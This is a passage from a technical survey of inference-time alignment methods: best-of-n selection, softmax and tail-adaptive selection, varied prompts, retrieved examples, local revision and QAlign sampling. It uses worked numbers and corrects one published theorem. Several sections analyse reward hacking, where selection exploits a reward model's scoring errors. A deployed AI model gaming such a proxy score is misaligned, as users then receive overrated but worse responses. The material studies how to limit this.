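InferenceTimePessimism is ahead in eight of the twelve comparisons, but the error margins overlap in all but one, GSM8K with the weakest reward model. The comparison also favours it, because it uses the best β while best-of-n selection uses one very large N. Sriraman and Block point out that best-of-n selection with a well-chosen N mostly did better in these experiments, either in accuracy or in the number of samples it needed. Huang and colleagues suspect that the differences are small because every answer was either right or wrong, and under their theory well-tuned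 best-of-n selection is nearly optimal in that case. They expect a larger gap on tasks such as grading whole proofs, but did not test this.

### Win rate instead of expected reward

Sriraman and Block reach a more favourable conclusion using different measures. They compare policies by win rate against the base policy, and they judge the reward model by its pairwise error, which is how often it ranks two responses drawn from the base policy differently from the true reward. A reversed order counts as 1, and a tie under only one of the two rewards counts as ½. In the example with 1% overrated responses, the order is wrong whenever exactly one of the two responses is overrated, so the pairwise error e is 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.02.

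Their bound for best-of-n selection, again up to a constant factor, is

win-rate regret ≤ N · e · log(1/e) + E(M), with M = N / log(1/e)

E(M) is the total amount by which the desired policy's probabilities exceed M times the base policy's. If the desired policy writes a particular note with probability 0.5 and the base policy writes it with probability 0.005, the note contributes 0.5 − 10 × 0.005 = 0.45 to E(10). As before, one term of the bound falls as the number of candidates N grows, and the other rises. With a pairwise error of 0.001, the rising term is 0.11 for 16 candidates and reaches 1 at about 145, where the bound becomes uninformative.

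They also prove that no method that samples and scores responses can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor in the worst case. Best-of-n selection with a well-chosen N is therefore close to optimal for win rate, but not for expected reward.

Much of the difference comes from measuring win rate instead of expected reward. Suppose one response in 10,000 has a true reward of 1 and all the others have rewards between 0 and 0.1. Even with exact scores, the best of 16 candidates almost always has a reward of at most 0.1, so its regret against a policy that always writes the rare response is about 0.9. But it beats a single draw 94% of the time, and the rare response beats one almost 100% of the time, so the win-rate regret is about 0.06. The difficult cases that Huang and colleagues construct depend on rare responses with high rewards, which have little effect on the win rate.

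Pairwise error and squared error can also disagree. A reward model that doubles every true reward has no pairwise error but may have a large squared error. If most responses are almost equally good, tiny scoring errors can reverse many comparisons while the squared error stays close to zero. Sriraman and Block argue that pairwise error is more natural because it matches how developers train reward models and how best-of-n selection uses them.

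The two analyses are compatible, and they agree when answers are either right or wrong. Which is more relevant depends on the application. Win rate counts a useless response and a dangerous one equally if both lose the comparison, so it is a poor guide where rare failures have severe consequences. Sriraman and Block prove that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a small regret in expected reward.

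Best-of-n selection can still lead to reward hacking under these assumptions. A simple proposed remedy is to draw N responses and return one at random from the N/M highest scorers, rounding up, where M is a chosen number. With N = 1,000 and M = 10, the method picks at random from the top 100. No response becomes more than about M times as likely as under the base policy, so the harm from scoring errors stops growing with N. The regret is at most about E(M) + M · e + 1/N.

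In the example where 1% of responses are overrated, those responses make up a tenth of the top tenth. A large pool therefore gives a bad result 10% of the time and an average true reward of 0.77. That is slightly better than InferenceTimePessimism at β = 0.05, though a different pattern of errors could reverse the order. Sriraman and Block prove that, for win rate, the χ² method's regret can exceed their own method's by any factor on some problems, even with the best β. Their paper is purely theoretical, and they expect plain best-of-n selection to remain more common where performance at very large N is unimportant.

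### Choosing N from data

All these guarantees depend on a setting (N, M or β) whose best value depends on unknown quantities. Schweisthal and colleagues estimate the best N from past data. Their method requires one response with a known true reward for each of many prompts, plus extra responses that need only reward model scores.

Their method weights each logged response by n·uⁿ⁻¹, where u is the fraction of other responses it beats, because best-of-n selection multiplies the response's probability by that factor. For n = 10, a response that beats 90% of the others gets a weight of 3.9, and one that beats half of them gets 0.02. The weighted average of the known rewards estimates how well best-of-10 would have done. A second model that predicts rewards makes the estimate more precise, and the estimate remains valid even if those predictions are poor.

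One rule for choosing the number of candidates, N, picks the value with the highest estimated reward. A more cautious rule, Safe Improvement, calculates a lower confidence limit for the improvement over a single draw. It picks the N with the highest limit, or uses N = 1 if no limit is above zero. With enough data, this keeps the chance of doing worse than the base policy below a chosen level. On GSM8K, with the language model Qwen3.5-4B and a weak reward model, the cautious rule made fewer harmful choices than the other rule, and both did much better than always using 256 candidates. The estimates become imprecise for large N because they depend on a few highly ranked responses.

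### Softmax selection and the shape of the scores

Another way to limit reward hacking is to choose at random from the pool, with better odds for higher scores. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, analyse a method called Soft Best-of-N, which selects candidate i with probability

exp(β · scoreᵢ) / Σ exp(β · scoreⱼ)

Here a larger β means stronger selection, the opposite of its role in InferenceTimePessimism. At β = 0 the choice is completely random, and as β grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n selection. The analysis first converts scores to ranks between 0 and 1. A candidate with rank 1 is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as one with rank 0.5 at β = 2, and 148 times as likely at β = 10.

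The divergence from the base policy is at most

log[N / (1 + (N − 1)·e^(−β))]

At β = 2 this bound is 1.66 nats for 16 candidates and 1.98 for 256, and it never exceeds 2. The usual formula for best-of-n selection gives 1.84 and 4.55. The bound comes from the extreme case where one candidate scores 1 and all the others score 0. That candidate is selected with probability 1/(1 + (N − 1)·e^(−β)), so selection can make a response at most N/(1 + (N − 1)·e^(−β)) times as likely as it is under the base policy. The same argument limits how often a user receives an overrated response. In the example where 1% of responses are overrated, β = 10 and a very large pool give an average true reward of 0.73.

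Aminian and colleagues also replace the average squared error with

(1/β) · log(average of exp[β · (score − true reward)²])

which gives large errors more weight as β grows. It equals the ordinary squared error when β approaches 0 and the largest squared error when β approaches infinity. In the same example it is about 0.03 at β = 2 and 0.5 at β = 10. Strong selection thus makes the rare errors matter much more. They report that softening the selection helps against reward hacking, especially when the reward model is poor.

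Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, adjust the strength of selection to each prompt. They measure how closely the top scores crowd towards the maximum of 1. If r₁, r₂, … are the scores in descending order, they calculate

κ = the average of log[(1 − r_(K+1)) / (1 − rᵢ)] over the top K scores

α = 1 + κ / (κ + κ₀)

where κ₀ is a constant. They then choose a candidate at random with weights [1 + (α − 1) · score/λ]^(1/(α−1)), where λ is a fixed setting. When α is close to 1, these are the exponential weights of Soft Best-of-N. When α is 2, the weight increases only linearly with the score.

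With K = 2 and κ₀ = 0.1, top three scores of 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50 give κ = 0.03 and α = 1.23. Scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80 give κ = 1.04 and α = 1.91, so selection is more cautious. With λ = 0.1, a score of 1 has 7.4 times the weight of a score of 0.8 as α approaches 1, but only 1.4 times at α = 1.5 and 1.2 times at α = 2.

Hsu and colleagues justify the rule with approximations for two extremes. When high scores are very rare, strong selection is necessary to benefit from them. They argue that when many responses score near the maximum, strong selection mainly increases the harm from scoring errors. They tested three language models and four reward models on GSM8K, MMLU and MATH, with pools of up to 1,024 candidates. As N grew, best-of-n selection and Soft Best-of-N typically improved and then declined, and the linear method stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached a higher true reward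 than the linear method without the later decline. The results were similar on AlpacaFarm, a test of human preferences in which another reward model stood in for the true reward.

The linear method in their formulas differs from the original InferenceTimePessimism in having no threshold below which a response is excluded. With λ = 0.05, a response that scores 0.5 has 52% of the weight of one that scores 1, whereas the threshold of 0.61 in the earlier example excludes it. If the experiments used the same formula, they may make InferenceTimePessimism look more conservative than it is. Best-of-Tails also uses only the scores, so it has no information about the reward model's errors. Its estimate of κ is noisy with fewer than about 50 candidates, which makes the method poorly suited to the small pools that many systems use.

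### Scoring errors when the candidates come from elsewhere

All these analyses measure scoring error on responses from the base policy. Varying the prompt, editing a response or changing the model's internal state produces candidates from a different proposal distribution q, on which the reward model may be less accurate. A simple bound, derived here rather than taken from the papers above, shows how much less. Let L be the largest value of q(y)/base(y). Then

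average squared error under q = Σ q(y) · error(y)²
= Σ base(y) · [q(y)/base(y)] · error(y)²
≤ L · ε²

If ε² is 0.01 and q makes some responses 20 times as likely, the squared error can rise to 0.2, and the root-mean-square error can rise from 0.1 to 0.45. This happens in the example with 1% overrated responses if q produces them 20% of the time. The best pool size then falls from about 10 to 2, and the highest average true reward falls from 0.74 to 0.38. But if q never produces the overrated responses, the error falls to zero.

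The pairwise error can grow faster, by a factor of up to L², because both responses being compared come from q. When Sriraman and Block measure win rate against another model's responses instead of the base policy's, the term for scoring errors grows by a related factor, the largest ratio of that model's probabilities to the base policy's.

A new proposal distribution may still be worthwhile because it can improve coverage. Since q makes no response more than L times as likely, it can reduce C to C/L at best. With L = 20, for example, C could fall from 100 to 5. Even if the squared error rises by the full factor of 20, C × ε² stays the same, and so does the lower bound on regret. But q can do harm if it makes overrated responses more common without making good ones more common.

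The numerical value of L is rarely useful for long responses, because the ratios for individual tokens multiply. If q makes each of 100 tokens 5% more likely, the whole response becomes 132 times as likely. If q can produce a response that the base policy never would, L is infinite and the bound is vacuous.

Any strategy that changes the candidate pool needs its own check of the reward model. The direct way is to draw candidates with the new method, have people judge them, and compare their judgements with the reward model's scores. But a random sample may miss the errors that matter if they are rare. Judging the responses that the full procedure selects is more efficient, because selection favours overrated responses. The check should use the same n as the final system, and anyone who later searches again with the same reward model needs to repeat it.

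## Candidates from varied prompts and examples

A system can build the candidate pool by writing several versions of the prompt and drawing one or a few responses from each. For the note about the barking dog, one version might assign the model the role of a mediator, and another might include two good notes about other disputes.

One reason to vary prompts and examples is that training can narrow the range of answers a model gives to any one prompt. Cognizant's *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026), a post about the company's own research, reports that reinforcement learning made the first answer more accurate but reduced the variety of answers across many draws. In some cases the model had a higher pass@k before this training than after.

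### Unequal chances of success

Suppose scoring is exact and a prompt has a 20% chance of producing a correct answer. Two draws from that prompt both fail 64% of the time (0.8²). If the two draws instead come from different versions of the prompt, one that never works and one that works 40% of the time, the average chance of success is still 20%, but both draws fail only 60% of the time.

The four points come from duplicate successes. Two draws at 20% both succeed 4% of the time, and the second success is then redundant. The unequal versions never both succeed, so the same expected number of successes covers more cases.

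The general proof uses the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means: for numbers that are not negative, the geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary average. Let p₁, …, pₙ be the success probabilities of n versions and p̄ their average. Applied to the failure probabilities, the inequality gives

[(1 − p₁) × … × (1 − pₙ)]^(1/n) ≤ [(1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₙ)] / n = 1 − p̄

Raising both sides to the power n gives

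(1 − p₁) × … × (1 − pₙ) ≤ (1 − p̄)ⁿ

The two sides are equal only if every version has the same chance of success. If two versions have chances p̄ − d and p̄ + d, the sides differ by d², which is 0.04 in the example.

The inequality compares the versions with their own average, which may be lower than the original prompt's success rate. Suppose the original prompt succeeds 20% of the time and two versions succeed 5% and 25% of the time. With one draw from each version, both draws fail 71% of the time, compared with 64% for two draws from the original. The versions average 15%, and two draws at that rate would both fail 72% of the time. The lower average therefore raises the failure rate by eight points, and varying the prompt lowers it by one.

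The chance that every draw fails also depends on how the system assigns draws to versions. The table gives this chance when one version never works and the other works 40% of the time.

| Draws | Half from each version | A random version for each draw | One random version for all draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 64% | 68% |
| 4 | 36% | 41% | 56% |
| 16 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 50% |

At 16 draws, varying the prompt helps mostly because the result doesn't depend on a single version, which might be a bad one. Someone who knew which version was good should use it for every draw, and two draws would then both fail only 36% of the time.

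The argument extends to graded scores because the inequality still holds, at every threshold s, with "scores s or less" in place of "fails". The best of one draw from each version is therefore at least as likely to exceed any given score as the best of n draws that each use a random version. This relation, called stochastic dominance, implies that the expected best score is also at least as high. The original prompt may still beat both.

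### A theorem about varied prompts

Wang and colleagues try to prove that varied prompts beat a fixed one over a whole set of questions. In their model, the system picks a version at random for each of N attempts, and a question counts as solved if at least one attempt is correct. Let f(x, v) be the probability that a single attempt at question x fails with version v of the prompt, and let version 0 be the original. They make two assumptions:

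- **Dispersion.** For every question that at least one version can solve, log f(x, v) differs from its average over the versions by at least μ on average, where μ is above zero and the same for all questions.
- **Fidelity.** For every version v and every N, the average of f(x, v)^N over the questions is at most 1 + ε times the average of f(x, 0)^N, where ε is at least 0 and less than 1.

Under the dispersion assumption, the choice of version must make a real difference to every solvable question. Under the fidelity assumption, using any one version for all N attempts must leave almost as few questions unsolved as using the original. The theorem then states that

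P_varied(N) ≤ [P_same(N) − P_same(∞)] / (1 + C_N) + P_varied(∞)

where P is the share of questions left unsolved and C_N grows at least in proportion to μ²N/(1 + ε). P(∞) is the share that would remain unsolved after unlimited attempts, and P_varied(∞) is at most P_same(∞). Wang and colleagues conclude that variation brings both faster convergence and a lower limiting error.

The proof uses another form of the inequality from the previous section. It compares the product of the failure probabilities of N different versions with the average of their Nth powers. For two versions with success probabilities of 0 and 0.4, the product is 0.6 and the average is (1 + 0.36)/2 = 0.68. The average is the failure rate from picking one version at random and using it for all N attempts. The fidelity assumption relates this average to the failure rate of the original prompt.

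Varying the prompt can lower the limiting error. Suppose a test has two questions. With the original prompt, the model solves the first question 40% of the time and never solves the second, and with a rephrased prompt it does the reverse. If only the original prompt is used, at least half the test stays unsolved. If each attempt uses one of the two prompts with equal probability, every attempt at either question has a 20% chance of success, and the unsolved share approaches zero as the number of attempts grows.

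However, the same example contradicts the inequality as printed. Both assumptions hold, with ε = 0. At N = 2 the original prompt leaves 68% unsolved on average and its limit is 50%, so the right-hand side is at most 18%, but P_varied(2) is 64%. The mistake is in the last step of the proof, which subtracts all the questions that the original prompt never solves, including those that another version can solve. Replacing P_same(∞) with P_varied(∞) makes the inequality compatible with the example, and for ε = 0 the earlier steps lead to this weaker form.

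After the correction, the varied method still has the lower limit, provided that the original prompt stays among the versions, but it does not always converge faster. In the example, each extra attempt multiplies the varied method's distance from its limit by 0.8 and the original prompt's by 0.6, so the varied method converges more slowly. It still solves more questions at every N above 1 because its limit is so much lower.

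The fidelity assumption is also stricter than it looks because it must hold for every N. If the original prompt fails 90% of the time on a single question and a new version fails 91% of the time, the ratio of their failure rates at N = 100 is (0.91/0.90)¹⁰⁰, or about 3, but the assumption allows at most 2. Wang and colleagues use fidelity as a guideline for choosing versions rather than assume it holds, and they advise testing each kind of change for lost quality before using it.

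### Diversity against fidelity

Since C_N depends on μ²/(1 + ε), a useful change to the prompt must alter the model's behaviour without making its answers much worse. Repeating the question word for word leaves μ close to zero. Adding irrelevant text may make the answers differ, but it raises ε.

To test this, Wang and colleagues had a model write five kinds of additions to mathematics and programming prompts:

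1. Tips for flavouring baked goods
2. General advice on studying or solving problems
3. Hints about a method for the question itself
4. Rephrasings of the question
5. Exact repetitions of the question

They sampled 40 solutions with each kind from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and repeated the experiment five times. The share of questions with at least one correct solution was highest with hints and fell toward both ends of the range. Baking tips and exact repetitions did not raise it and sometimes lowered it.

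This pattern fits the trade-off, but it has another explanation. A hint about the method gives the model useful information, so it could raise the success rate of every draw even if all the draws received the same hint. The experiment can't separate the two effects because it recorded how similar each addition was to the question, not μ or ε. A test by Wang and colleagues on HumanEval comes closer. They supplied 1, 50 or 100 different hints per problem, all from the same model. The single hint gave clearly worse results than the larger sets, which suggests that variety helps beyond the value of a typical hint. The proof also compares keeping one version with mixing many.

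### Results on mathematics, code and multiple choice

The main experiments used 100 answers per question, sampled from GPT-4o-mini at a temperature of 0.6. Hints came from GPT-4o-mini itself, the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, or a group of four models that included both. The table gives the percentage of questions with at least one correct answer among the 100.

| Test | Original prompt | Own hints | GPT-3.5 Turbo's hints | Four models' hints |
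|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (200 multiple-choice questions) | 78.5 | 83.5 | 80.0 | 87.0 |
| MATH (100 problems) | 73.0 | 76.0 | 74.0 | 79.0 |
| HumanEval (164 programming problems) | 90.9 | 93.3 | 92.1 | 95.1 |

The largest gains Wang and colleagues report, 10.8%, 8.2% and 4.7%, are relative to the original scores. In absolute terms, they are 8.5, 6 and 4.3 percentage points. The gain on MATH is six problems and the gain on HumanEval is seven. The hints from four models also add knowledge from the other three, so the second column of results better measures how much variety alone can help one model.

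The multiple-choice figures can be misleading. If a question has ten options, 100 random guesses will almost certainly include the right one. A prompt that only spreads the model's answers across more options can therefore raise this score without improving the model's reasoning.

Simpler prompt changes also worked. Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT write fixed lists of roles, such as "innovator" or "perfectionist", and of instructions, such as writing the tests before the program. On MBPP, a set of 399 short programming problems, instructions raised the share solved within 100 draws from 82.1% to 89.9%, while roles raised it only to 82.6%. Lines from Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem "Jabberwocky", used as a control, gave 81.6%, so changing the prompt is not enough by itself. The solutions written under different instructions were also worded less alike than the others.

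With only 10 draws on HumanEval, rephrasing the problem produced relative gains of 6.5% to 13.7% across four models, using the best of three rephrasing methods for each model. Translating the problem into Chinese and back produced a 5.7% gain with GPT-4o-mini.

Raising the temperature also varies the answers and takes no extra work. Wang and colleagues tried five temperatures from 0 to 1.4 on HumanEval. The best result with varied instructions was 2.6% above the best with the original prompt, and the best with hints from GPT-3.5 Turbo was 1.3% above it. These gains are smaller than most of the others, but the comparison is fairer because the original prompt was also tested at its best temperature.

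Wang and colleagues conclude that weaker models benefit more from variation, but two sizes of Qwen2.5 benefited about equally on HumanEval relative to the number of problems they had left to solve. With hints from four models, the 7-billion-parameter version went from 90.9% to 96.3%, and the 72-billion version from 96.3% to 98.2%. Unsolved problems fell from 15 to 6 for the smaller model and from 6 to 3 for the larger one. These are reductions of 60% and 50%, a small difference given so few problems.

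Varying the role or instruction takes about as many output tokens as reusing the original prompt, but hints require extra calls to write them. Wang and colleagues counted the output tokens from both writing the hints and generating solutions, with up to 50 draws per HumanEval problem. Sampling with hints still produced solutions to more problems than ordinary sampling for the same number of output tokens. Asking for 10 or 50 hints in one call worked better than asking for one at a time. Their count leaves out input tokens, which matter more here than in ordinary sampling because each different prompt must be processed separately, while a prompt shared by all n draws can be processed once and the result reused.

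### Majority voting and self-assessment

The figures above apply when someone can recognise a correct answer. On mathematical problems, a common alternative is majority voting, which returns the most frequent final answer. With enough draws, best-of-n selection with exact scoring succeeds if the correct answer has any chance of appearing, but majority voting succeeds only if the correct answer is the most likely one.

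Varying the prompt can make voting less accurate. Suppose the original prompt gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 35% of the time, so a vote over many samples picks the right answer. If a second prompt gives the right answer 20% of the time and the same wrong answer 35% of the time, sampling equally from both prompts gives the right answer 30% of the time and that wrong answer 35% of the time, so the vote is wrong. On MATH, Wang and colleagues found no consistent benefit from varied prompts under majority voting.

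Sampling from several versions of a prompt can help a vote if the versions make different mistakes. Suppose two versions each give the right answer 30% of the time and a particular wrong answer 40% of the time. Either version alone loses the vote. But if their common wrong answers differ, and neither version ever gives the other's, each of those answers makes up only 20% of an equal mixture, and the right answer wins with 30%.

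Wang and colleagues also let GPT-4o-mini judge its own solutions, and varied prompts still did better. But both tests were lenient. On MATH, a problem counted as solved if any of the ten highest-rated solutions was correct. On HumanEval, the model wrote ten tests for each problem, and a program had to pass only one of them. Neither measures how often the system would be correct if it could return only one answer.

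The accompanying theorem has a similar limitation. It assumes that the best correct solution's underlying score is at least γ above that of every wrong one and that random errors of typical size σ blur the scores. The chance that this solution is missing from the top k of N is then at most

((N − 1)/k) · exp(−γ²/(4σ²))

With 100 candidates and γ equal to 4σ, the bound is 18% for the top ten. For the top candidate alone, it exceeds 100% and is therefore uninformative.

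### Open-ended requests

All six benchmarks that Wang and colleagues used have answers that a computer can check. The inequality for unequal chances also applies to open-ended requests, but the measured gains may not. The role a model was playing when it wrote a correct number doesn't matter, but in a note to a neighbour the role shapes the tone, which is much of what the reader judges. A model playing a lawyer might write something like the full-page letter about noise rules. Fidelity is therefore harder to keep, and checking it requires human judgements instead of an answer key.

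Another difficulty is that a changed prompt can exploit the reward model's errors, just as selection can. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a calculated example with five possible outputs, in which a limited change to the prompt reached a score of 0.870 while the true reward fell from 0.31 to 0.04.

A direct test for open-ended writing would have people compare the responses selected from two pools generated with the same amount of compute, one from varied prompts and one from the original prompt at its best temperature. Results on mathematics and code are a reason to run this test, but they aren't enough to predict its outcome.

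### Worked examples and Best-of-Better-N

Worked examples in the prompt can vary the answers and also make good ones more common. The model picks up a pattern from the examples without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning.

*Instantly Learning Preference Alignment via In-context DPO*, by Song, Fan and colleagues, uses examples for both generation and selection. The model writes candidates after reading the examples, then scores each one by comparing its states with and without the examples, so it needs no separate reward model. The drawback is that the same examples influence both steps. If they favour long answers, for instance, the candidates will tend to be long and the scores may favour the longest.

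Lei, Hsu and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Better-N*, keep a separate reward model and use examples to improve the coverage of high-reward responses. Their method works as follows:

1. Retrieve examples with high rewards that are relevant to the request and the task.
2. Have the base policy rewrite the retrieved responses to fit the format and style of the task.
3. Put the rewritten examples in the prompt and generate N candidates.
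4. Select among the candidates with the reward model.

The second step rewrites the examples, not the candidates. A retrieved solution might have the right method but the wrong layout, and a model that imitates its examples would copy both.

Even a modest shift can matter a lot when good responses are rare. If the examples raise the probability of a good response from 0.1% to 2%, the chance of at least one among 16 candidates rises from 1.6% to 28%, and the number of draws needed for a 95% chance falls from 2,995 to 149. Varying the prompt at the same average success rate could not achieve this, because when successes are rare, there are few duplicate successes to avoid.

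Lei and colleagues analyse mathematically how examples shift a transformer's output towards high-reward responses. They test the method with several base policies on mathematical reasoning and safety, and report better results with the same number of candidates and equal results with fewer. Their scores are 88.7% on GSM8K, 54.4% on MATH500 and 43.9 on SORRY-Bench, a safety test. Comparing these with the same model's scores without examples would show how much the examples contributed.

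A comparison at the same N also favours the method, because N counts the candidates but not the calls that rewrite the examples. If a request needs four rewritten examples and N is 4, the model runs eight times, so ordinary best-of-8 would be a fairer baseline. At N = 64, the four extra calls hardly matter. A developer could also store the rewritten examples and reuse them for later requests of the same type. The longer prompt still takes extra compute, but the model can process it once for all N candidates if they use the same examples.

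If every candidate imitates the same few examples, the pool may be better on average but less varied, so raising N may help less. Giving different examples to different draws would combine the two approaches in this section. Some sets of examples would work better than others, and by the inequality for unequal chances, this variation would help as long as the average success rate did not fall.

The method also depends on what the collection contains and how its entries are scored. A request unlike anything in the collection gets only loosely related examples, and in Wang and colleagues' experiment such additions helped less than specific hints. If the collection includes the charming note that never mentions the barking, with a score of 2.1, the system may retrieve it as a model for new notes.

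## Candidates made by changing a base response

Instead of generating every candidate from scratch, as in the strategies described so far, a system can write one response, make several changed versions of it and select among them. It can change the text or the numbers inside the model that produced it. In both cases the candidates share a base response, so their scores tend to be correlated. This makes selection less effective unless the base response was good.

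### Revision by the model

The simplest method is to give the model the request and a draft, and prompt it to write a better version. Some systems first prompt the model to list the draft's faults. For example, one revision of note D, the curt complaint with "please", might add the hours of the barking, and another might add a suggestion to chat at the weekend.

Separate revisions of a fixed draft are independent draws. However, the draft itself is random, and a poor one can make every candidate in the pool worse, as can a bad version of the prompt if the system uses it for every draw.

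Starting each revision from its own draft avoids this but doubles the compute. A remedy that takes less compute is to write a few drafts and revise the one with the highest score. Whether this beats independent sampling depends on how much the revisions vary.

The size of the change matters too. *Test-Time Alignment for Large Language Models via Textual Model Predictive Control* (2026) explains that revising whole responses requires searching an enormous space of possible texts, while steering one token at a time requires a long series of choices before the response is finished. The paper proposes a solution that borrows a planning technique from control engineering.

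### How much similarity costs

Suppose the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and any two candidates' scores have correlation ρ. Each score can then be written as

score = mean + √ρ · (shared part) + √(1 − ρ) · (individual part)

Only the individual part helps selection, so the expected gain of the best candidate is √(1 − ρ) times the gain for independent candidates.

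| Correlation ρ | Gain with 4 candidates | Gain with 16 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.03 | 1.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

At ρ = 0.9, sixteen candidates give no more improvement than two independent ones. With 100 candidates, the improvement is only 0.79 standard deviations, less than three independent ones would give.

When the candidates share an opening and the model rewrites the rest, ρ is the share of the variance in scores that the opening explains. For example, if the first two sentences of a note to a neighbour largely determine whether the neighbour will take offence, rewriting the last sentence sixteen times achieves little.

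### Starting from the best of several drafts

In the table, the base response is an ordinary draw. A system with a budget of 16 responses can instead draw 4, keep the best, and make the other 12 by perturbing it. If it drew all 16 independently, the expected best score would be 1.77.

The best of 4 drafts has an expected score of 1.03. If perturbations neither improve nor worsen a response on average, and their scores vary around its score with standard deviation s, the best of 12 adds about 1.63 · s. The second plan wins if

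1.03 + 1.63 · s > 1.77, or s > 0.45

The perturbations must therefore vary almost half as much as independent responses do. Changing a few words is unlikely to achieve that.

The assumption of no average loss also favors the second plan. A draft that is the best of four probably had some luck in every part, and rewriting a part loses the luck in it. Suppose the score is the sum of two independent contributions, one from the kept part and one from the rewritten part, each with half the variance. The rewrites then have a spread of 0.71, and the calculation above would give a best score of 2.18. Allowing for the lost luck, the expected best of the draft and its 12 rewrites is only about 1.7. If the kept part has nine tenths of the variance, it is about 1.5. However the variance is divided between the two parts, the second plan's expected best score is never clearly above 1.77.

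Partial rewriting saves computation. If the model rewrites half of each response, 4 drafts and 12 rewrites take about as many output tokens as 10 full responses, whose expected best score is 1.54. In the example with equal halves, the second plan therefore has a higher expected best score than full responses that use the same number of tokens, though its score is slightly lower than that of an equal number of full responses.

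### Responses that improve in steps

Local search has a larger advantage when a good response needs several traits that rarely occur together. Suppose a good note must both admit that the walls are thin and offer to walk the dog. If each trait appears in 10% of independent drafts, and the two are unrelated, then 1% of drafts have both. The chance that sixteen independent drafts include at least one good note is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%.

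Suppose the system starts from a draft with neither trait and makes two rounds of eight edits. In the first round, each edit has a 20% chance of adding the first trait. The system keeps the highest-scoring edit, and in the second round each edit has a 20% chance of adding the other trait. Each round succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%, so both succeed 69% of the time.

This works only if the scorer rates a note with one trait above a note with neither. If it rates them equally and the system picks an edit at random after the first round, the chance of success falls to 0.2 × 83%, or 17%. Nearly all the advantage therefore comes from the scorer's ability to detect partial improvement.

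The other assumptions matter less. If an edit has only a 10% chance of adding a trait, the same as a fresh draft's chance of having it, the two rounds still succeed 32% of the time. If instead each edit in the second round has a 20% chance of losing the first trait, the success rate falls from 69% to 63%.

The gap widens with the number of traits. If k unrelated traits each appear with probability p, an independent draw has them all with probability pᵏ, so finding such a response takes 1/pᵏ draws on average. Adding the traits one at a time takes about k/p edits, provided that no edit loses one. With three traits at 10%, that is 1,000 draws compared with 30 edits. This simple model shows how parallel and sequential search differ, but real responses seldom divide into traits that can be added separately. An offer to walk the dog may lower the score until the rest of the note explains it, so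 a search that always keeps the highest scorer would discard the version with the offer.

### Partial resampling in QAlign

QAlign, the method by Faria and Smith that rewrites a response from a random position, has a different aim from best-of-n selection. It tries to draw responses from

target(y) ∝ base(y) · exp(score(y) / β)

where β is a positive setting. This distribution gives the highest average score for a given KL divergence from the base policy. A smaller β favours high scores more strongly.

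The target's normalising constant is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute. QAlign avoids it by constructing a Markov chain, a sequence in which each response depends only on the one before. Each step works as follows:

1. Pick a position in the current response at random, with every token equally likely.
2. Keep the text before that position and have the base policy write the rest again.
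3. Score the new response and accept it with the probability below. If it is rejected, the current response counts once more.

accept = min{1, exp[(new score − old score) / β] × (old length / new length)}

The base policy's probabilities cancel out of this rule because the policy generates the new ending in the same proportions that the target requires. The length ratio corrects for the random choice of position. A response of 80 tokens has 80 possible positions, so each is less likely to be chosen than in a response of 60 tokens.

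Suppose the current response is note B, with a score of 1.4 and a length of 60 tokens. The method keeps the first 40 tokens, and the model writes a longer ending that brings the note to 80 tokens and a score of 1.2. With β = 0.5, the acceptance probability is

exp(−0.2 / 0.5) × 60/80 = 0.67 × 0.75 = 0.50

The worse note therefore replaces B half the time. If the note had scored 1.9, the expression would be 2.04, and the method would always accept it. Occasionally accepting a lower-scoring response lets the chain leave a response that no single rewrite can improve.

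QAlign chooses its final response by agreement among the responses in the chain, not by highest score. On questions with a definite answer, it returns the most frequent answer. For open-ended text, it returns the response that shares the most wording with the others.

### What convergence of the chain guarantees

By the theorem behind QAlign, the distribution of the current response approaches the target as the number of steps grows without limit, whatever the starting response. The chain can reach anything the base policy can write because a step can start from the first token.

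As in InferenceTimePessimism, β alone sets how strongly the scores count, and more steps only bring the chain closer to the target. Faria and Smith relate QAlign to best-of-n selection by matching the most likely score under each method. If scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, their approximation pairs best-of-16 with β = 0.62σ and best-of-1,024 with β = 0.32σ. The match is incomplete because the scores that best-of-n selects become less spread out as n grows, while the target's spread stays the same.

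A fixed β limits reward hacking. In the earlier example, 1% of responses have a score of 1 and a true reward of 0. With β = 0.1, these responses make up 20% of the target distribution, and the average true reward is 0.64, compared with 0.74 for best-of-n selection at its best pool size and 0.07 with 256 candidates. This limit no longer applies if someone uses the chain as a candidate pool and returns its highest-scoring response, because a long chain will almost certainly contain an overrated response, which will then be selected.

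The theorem gives no rate of convergence. A standard argument supplies a rough one by counting only the steps that rewrite the whole response. Let L be the length of the longest response and W the largest value of target(y)/base(y). After T steps, the probabilities that the chain and the target give to any set of responses differ by at most

(1 − 1/(L · W))^T

With L = 200, W = 100 and T = 1,024, the bound is 0.95, which is almost no guarantee. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 60,000 steps. Rejection sampling with a known W would need an average of 100 independent draws to produce an exact sample from the same target. Partial rewrites may make the real chain much faster than the bound suggests, but they can also leave it stuck for a long time. If two groups of good responses have different openings, moving between them requires a cut near the start, and most cuts come later.

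*ETS* (2026) also samples from the same kind of target. It estimates the effect of the reward by repeated sampling during generation and proves how fast the estimate converges.

### QAlign's measurements

Faria and Smith ran two sets of experiments. The numbers here come from the second version of their paper, whose headline figures differ from those in the first.

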